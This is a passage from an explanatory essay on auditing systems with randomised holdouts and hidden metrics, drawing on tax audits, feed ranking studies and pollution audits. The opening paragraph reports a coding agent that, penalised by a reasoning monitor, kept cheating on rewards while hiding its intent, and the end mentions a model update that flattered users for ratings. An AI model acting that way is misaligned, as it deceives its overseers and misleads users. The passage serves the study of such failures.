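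Training a model directly on the hidden measure is the extreme case. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a second model to read a coding agent's written reasoning and catch plans to cheat. This worked well until they also penalised the agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor no longer caught it.

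### Rationing the answers

Sometimes a team needs to consult hidden data repeatedly. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to do this. "Holdout" here means held-out test data, not a group of people left outside a system.

The team has its own data and an auditor keeps a second, hidden set. Suppose a fraud team reports that a new rule catches 80% of fraud in its data. The auditor works out the same figure on the hidden set and compares the two:

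- If they differ by less than a threshold of, say, 2 points, the auditor just repeats the team's 80%. The team learns that its figure is about right and nothing more.
- If they differ by more, because the hidden figure is 71%, the auditor adds a little random noise and answers with something like 71.4%. This answer uses up one unit of a fixed budget.

The auditor also adds noise to the threshold, so that the team can't locate it exactly by asking about many slightly different rules. When the budget for corrections runs out, the auditor has to collect new data. Confirming that the team's figure agrees with the hidden data uses almost none of this budget, so a careful team can ask a huge number of questions. The number of corrections the auditor can give grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden cases.

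To show the danger of ordinary reuse of held-out data, Dwork and colleagues generated data in which no variable predicted the outcome. An analyst picked variables that seemed to work in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them. On the held-out data, the combination appeared to be right more than 60% of the time, although its real accuracy was 50%. With the rationed answers, the analyst got an accuracy estimate close to 50%.

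This solves only the part of the problem that comes from chance. It guarantees that answers stay close to what the hidden measure would show in the whole population. If the measure itself is flawed, for example because the buyers favour fashionable brands, even a perfectly protected survey will accurately reproduce the flawed figure. Correcting a lasting flaw like this requires a different measure, because new data only fix the problem of overused samples.

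### Secrecy as a deterrent

Besides detecting gaming, a hidden metric might discourage it if people know that a second measure exists but not what it is. Ederer, Holden and Meyer analysed this idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an employer needs a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier.

A support worker has ten hours to divide between answering quickly and solving difficult complaints. If the employer openly pays £5 an hour for either task, the worker earns £50 however they divide the time, and even a slight preference for quick answers leads them to neglect the complaints. If the employer instead pays £10 an hour for only one of the tasks, chosen by a secret coin toss, a worker who puts all ten hours into one task earns either £100 or nothing, while one who splits the time evenly earns £50 for certain. Anyone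 who dislikes risk will prefer the even split.

Secrecy works by making unbalanced effort risky, so its effect depends on the worker's attitude to risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would balance their effort no more than before. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is more likely to beat an open scheme when the employer badly needs both tasks done, the worker has only a weak preference between them, the worker is considerably risk-averse, and the measurement errors are small or strongly correlated. Secrecy also exposes workers to more risk for the same total effort, so they may want higher pay.

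A hidden metric is of limited use against a training process. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on a reward, normally maximises the average reward. If a developer chooses at random which of two tests will count, the model should learn much the same thing as if the developer had openly averaged the two.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2023) offers a wider set of remedies. An organisation can use several different measures, keep some of them secret, choose among them at random, or decide on the exact measure only after the work is done. Each makes it harder to plan around a particular number. Using several measures probably helps most when they have different weaknesses, since five surveys with the same flattering question are little better than one. The covariance c matters in an audit for the same reason.

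A secret measure deters gaming only if it has consequences, but those consequences give people a reason to find out what it is and raise their scores on it, which makes it less useful for auditing. An organisation that wants both deterrence and auditing should probably use one secret measure for pay and keep another that doesn't affect pay.

### Is it fair to judge people by a secret measure?

People who don't know the criteria can't choose to meet them, and they can't easily challenge a mistake. A loan applicant who learns only that a secret score was too low doesn't know whether to pay off a debt or correct an error in the file. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, partly for this reason. Secrecy also favours people with connections, who may hear about the measure when others don't, and it makes a biased criterion harder to discover.

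The objection is much weaker if nobody uses the measure to make decisions about individuals. NAEP scores, for example, never caused a pupil to fail a year or a teacher to lose a bonus. Klein and colleagues recommend periodic "audit testing" of this kind. They also suggest using one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another, based on samples and outside examiners, for decisions about teachers and schools. The shop similarly uses its survey to evaluate the recommendation system, not the customers.

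Where the measure does affect people, an organisation can publish what it expects and hide only the specific questions. School exams work this way. Pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, and this is generally accepted as fair. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* follow the same rule, because a program that meets the published specification passes them. Secretly requiring a program to combine features in a way the specification never mentioned would be unfair to a human programmer, and the auditor would learn little about gaming from the result.

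This answer is less convincing when the criteria are hard to describe without giving away a loophole. If a bank tells applicants that it looks for new credit lines opened just before an application, applicants will open them earlier. The bank could instead keep the criterion hidden and have an independent reviewer check it, hear appeals and publish it once the bank stops using it. Applicants would still have to trust the reviewer, and someone who opened three credit cards for innocent reasons may never learn why the bank rejected their application.

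Texas released its TAAS questions after every exam, which let parents see what the state was testing, and then wrote new questions that looked very much like the old ones. Klein and colleagues suspect that this made narrow coaching easier. A state that releases its questions therefore needs to change their style from year to year, but bigger changes make scores harder to compare across years.

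## What does each method catch that the other misses?

A holdout changes who gets the system, while a hidden metric changes what the organisation measures. Suppose a social media company launches a new ranking system for its feed and keeps some users in a holdout. Its target metric is clicks per session. An outside firm also asks a random sample of users whether they are satisfied, and doesn't pass the answers to the ranking team. A year later the company has these figures:

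| Group | Clicks per session | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before launch | 9 | 64% |
| Treated group, a year later | 12 | 57% |
| Holdout, a year later | 10 | 60% |

The apparent effect of the system depends on which of these figures the company uses:

| Comparison | Target metric | Hidden metric |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group with everyone before launch | +3 clicks | −7 points |
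| Treated group with the holdout | +2 clicks | −3 points |

If the company only compares clicks before and after the launch, it credits the system with 3 extra clicks. The holdout reduces this to 2, because people without the system also clicked more than before, but the launch still looks like a success. If the company has the survey but no holdout, it attributes a 7-point drop in satisfaction to the system. With both, it learns that the system added 2 clicks and lowered satisfaction by 3 points. The holdout corrects the size of each effect, and the survey shows that satisfaction fell while clicks rose.

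Even the 3-point estimate of the system's harm may be too low. Satisfaction in the holdout fell by 4 points, perhaps because the year's news was bad, or perhaps because the new ranking rewarded angry posts and people in the holdout read them too. If this interference caused the whole fall in the holdout, the system lowered satisfaction by the full 7 points. Combining the two methods doesn't show how much of the holdout's fall each cause explains.

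The combination also needs a large holdout. By the earlier formula, the company needs about 2,090 survey answers from the holdout for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57%, even with a vast number of answers from the treated group. Only about 3% of Facebook's ad-free group completed the survey about giving up Facebook. At that rate, the company would have to hold out about 70,000 people.

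### What Twitter's users wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* applied both ideas to Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

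The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

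Twitter's own randomised tests had found that ranking increases time spent on the platform, and users in its long-running chronological holdout saw fewer posts. But participants said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and the ranked political tweets less. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially for political tweets.

Each participant rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between people could not distort the comparison and nobody had to go without ranking. This also means the study can't show what months without ranking would do. Ranking had also influenced the chronological feed by affecting whom people followed and probably what they wrote. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

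In an exploratory analysis, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want to see is therefore an incomplete measure if the goal includes a less divided public.

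Many platforms already predict how users would answer such questions and use the predictions to rank content. This may well improve the feed, but the platform then needs a different question for its audit.

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how a feedback loop might cause the mismatch. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that ranking amplified tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

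Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible for the mismatch. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Users who argue with a post may therefore get more posts like it, which they argue with in turn. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it with an experiment. X could test it by ignoring replies when ranking posts for a random group of users. If the mismatch shrank in that group, replies would be part of the cause.

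### Random tax audits

A tax authority, like an insurer looking for fraudulent claims, learns nothing from the cases it doesn't inspect. It can audit a random group more thoroughly than usual, rather than leaving that group alone. Selection doesn't depend on the model's predictions, as in a holdout, and the audits measure the goal better than the authority's everyday figures do, as a hidden metric would.

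The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run both targeted and random audits for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written with IRS staff, explains that the agency's ordinary audits check particular issues in suspicious tax returns. Its research audits check almost every line of a random sample of returns, with different sampling rates for different types of taxpayer. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, and to train a model that selects returns for ordinary audits. It has not used the ordinary audits for either task, so the model's past choices don't affect its training data.

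Research audits bring in less money per case and burden many honest people, so Henderson and colleagues looked for a single set of audits that could both raise revenue and estimate the tax gap. Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, predicts the underpayment on each return and groups returns with similar predictions. It assigns more audits to groups with higher predictions but selects returns at random within each group. Because each return's probability of being audited is known, inverse-propensity weighting can turn the results into an estimate for the whole population.

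They tested this on past research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year a program picked 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it learned the results a year later. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average underpayment:

| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
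| Adaptive bin sampling, best setting for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, another setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all the bias and found only about 5% less tax than choosing the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. But its estimates varied a lot. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31% for adaptive bin sampling at its best revenue setting and about 19% for choosing the highest predictions. With only 600 audits a year, the biased estimate from choosing the highest predictions would therefore tend to be closer to the truth.

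More audits strengthen the case for the unbiased method. If its spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 15,000 audits would reduce it from 31% to about 6%, but the other method's bias might not shrink. Henderson and colleagues add that many public agencies can't accept an estimate that may be biased by an unknown amount.

Random inspection burdens the people inspected, unlike a medical holdout, which burdens the people left out. More than half of the fully random audits found less than $200.

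### What random audits still miss

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes how the IRS cut its research audits from about 45,000 returns for the tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS now uses machine learning to group the returns, and only 1,500 of the 4,000 come from a random sample of the whole population. It chose the other 2,500 because auditing them was likely to lead to large changes in tax. If nothing else about the design had changed, going from 14,200 random audits to 1,500 would roughly triple the sampling error.

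The IRS hopes to offset the smaller sample by adding data from ordinary audits. But it chose those cases partly with its model, so adding them could bring back the problem that random selection avoids. The agency would have to correct for this, and would still need enough random audits to check the correction. In follow-up notes running to August 2025, GAO reports that the IRS had not finished documenting how it will evaluate the new sample.

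Random selection doesn't correct for what auditors miss. The IRS's audits implied that individuals underreported their tax by $145 billion a year in 2014–2016. The IRS raised this to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for what its auditors failed to find. Nearly half of the final figure therefore depends on that adjustment, and GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why its auditors missed so much.

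The estimates also get out of date. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* notes that the projected gap of $696 billion for 2022 relies partly on audits of returns from 2014–2016. The IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, and its chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. Johnson, who set up the agency's current research programme, argues that regular updates are needed to judge the effects of recent staffing changes and tax laws. Projections that assume compliance has stayed the same since 2016 can't show whether having fewer auditors has reduced it.

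### Checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reports high readings may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

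They chose about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other factories paid their auditors about 24,000 on average, often less than proper measurements cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
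- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

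The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, actual pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new rules.

The regulator needed both the control group and the repeated readings to learn how the reform affected both the auditors and pollution. Over the two years, auditors reported pollution that was 0.10 standard deviations higher at the factories under the new rules, because the auditors had become more honest. If the regulator had compared the two groups using only the auditors' reports, it would have concluded that the reform increased pollution. If it had only repeated the readings under the old rules, it would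 have caught the auditors lying, but it wouldn't have known whether the reform made the factories cleaner.

The size of the improvement is less certain. A few control factories had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence lowers the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

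Paying auditors according to a hidden metric was less risky here than usual, because the easiest way to match an independent reading was to take an honest reading. But Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that the checks also affected the control group. Auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a recent check, presumably because they now expected more checks. If a regulator used the same secret check for years, it would eventually be measuring how auditors behave when they expect to be checked.

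### The two methods compared

The table compares a holdout with a hidden metric that an organisation collects only from its treated group:

| Problem | Randomised holdout | Hidden metric |
|---|---|---|
| False credit | Removes it, apart from interference | Can't separate the system's effect from other changes |
| Reversal over time | Shows it if the holdout runs long enough | May give an early warning, if the measure responds sooner |
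| Corrupted training data | Provides cases the system hasn't affected | Can reveal the damage but rarely provides replacement data |
| Inflated metric | Misses it if both groups use the same flawed measure | Detects it unless the two measures share the flaw |
| Harm to those left out | Likely if the system helps people | None, because nobody is left out |
| Wear from repeated use | Chance errors build up if a team keeps choosing by its results | The same, and lasting flaws build up too |
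| Need for a good measure of the goal | Not for showing what the system caused, but needed to judge whether it is good | Essential |

A company that can use only one method should run a holdout if it trusts the target metric more than its explanation of why the metric rose. Otherwise, it should add a second measure. eBay measured sales well but was wrong about what caused them, so switching off the ads was the right test. Kentucky's problem was the measure itself, its school tests, so it needed a second one.

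### Choosing a method for each setting

A payments company mainly needs a holdout, because it has no outcomes for blocked payments, and a hidden metric collected only from completed payments can't supply them. Staff could carry out a cheaper form of inspection by phoning a random sample of blocked customers to ask whether their payments were genuine. This would let no fraud through, but some thieves would lie convincingly and some honest customers wouldn't answer.

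For a clinical score, outcomes such as death are close to what the hospital cares about, so a hidden metric is again less urgent. The hospital still needs a holdout to retrain the score, unless going without the score could seriously harm patients. In that case it should run a trial when it first introduces the score and keep detailed records of treatment afterwards. If it judges wards by complications that their own staff record, an outside doctor should also review a random sample of patient files. Otherwise a ward could improve its figures by recording fewer complications.

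A feed needs both methods, because usage can rise for reasons unrelated to ranking and people may use a feed they don't like. The platform should ask the holdout and the treated group the same survey questions, and leave the answers to at least one question out of both the ranking and the team's bonuses.

For an AI model trained on user feedback, the hidden metric should come first because a model can get good ratings while flattering users, as the GPT-4o update showed. With users' permission, a developer could have expert reviewers check a random sample of conversations for accuracy and flattery. The developer should keep the reviewers' scores out of training and use them only to veto a release.

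A holdout is useful for effects that take months to appear, such as users tiring of flattery or relying too much on the model. The developer could keep a random group of users on the previous model and have the reviewers judge conversations from both groups without knowing which model wrote the answers. This would compare the two models, but it wouldn't show how people would manage without an AI model.
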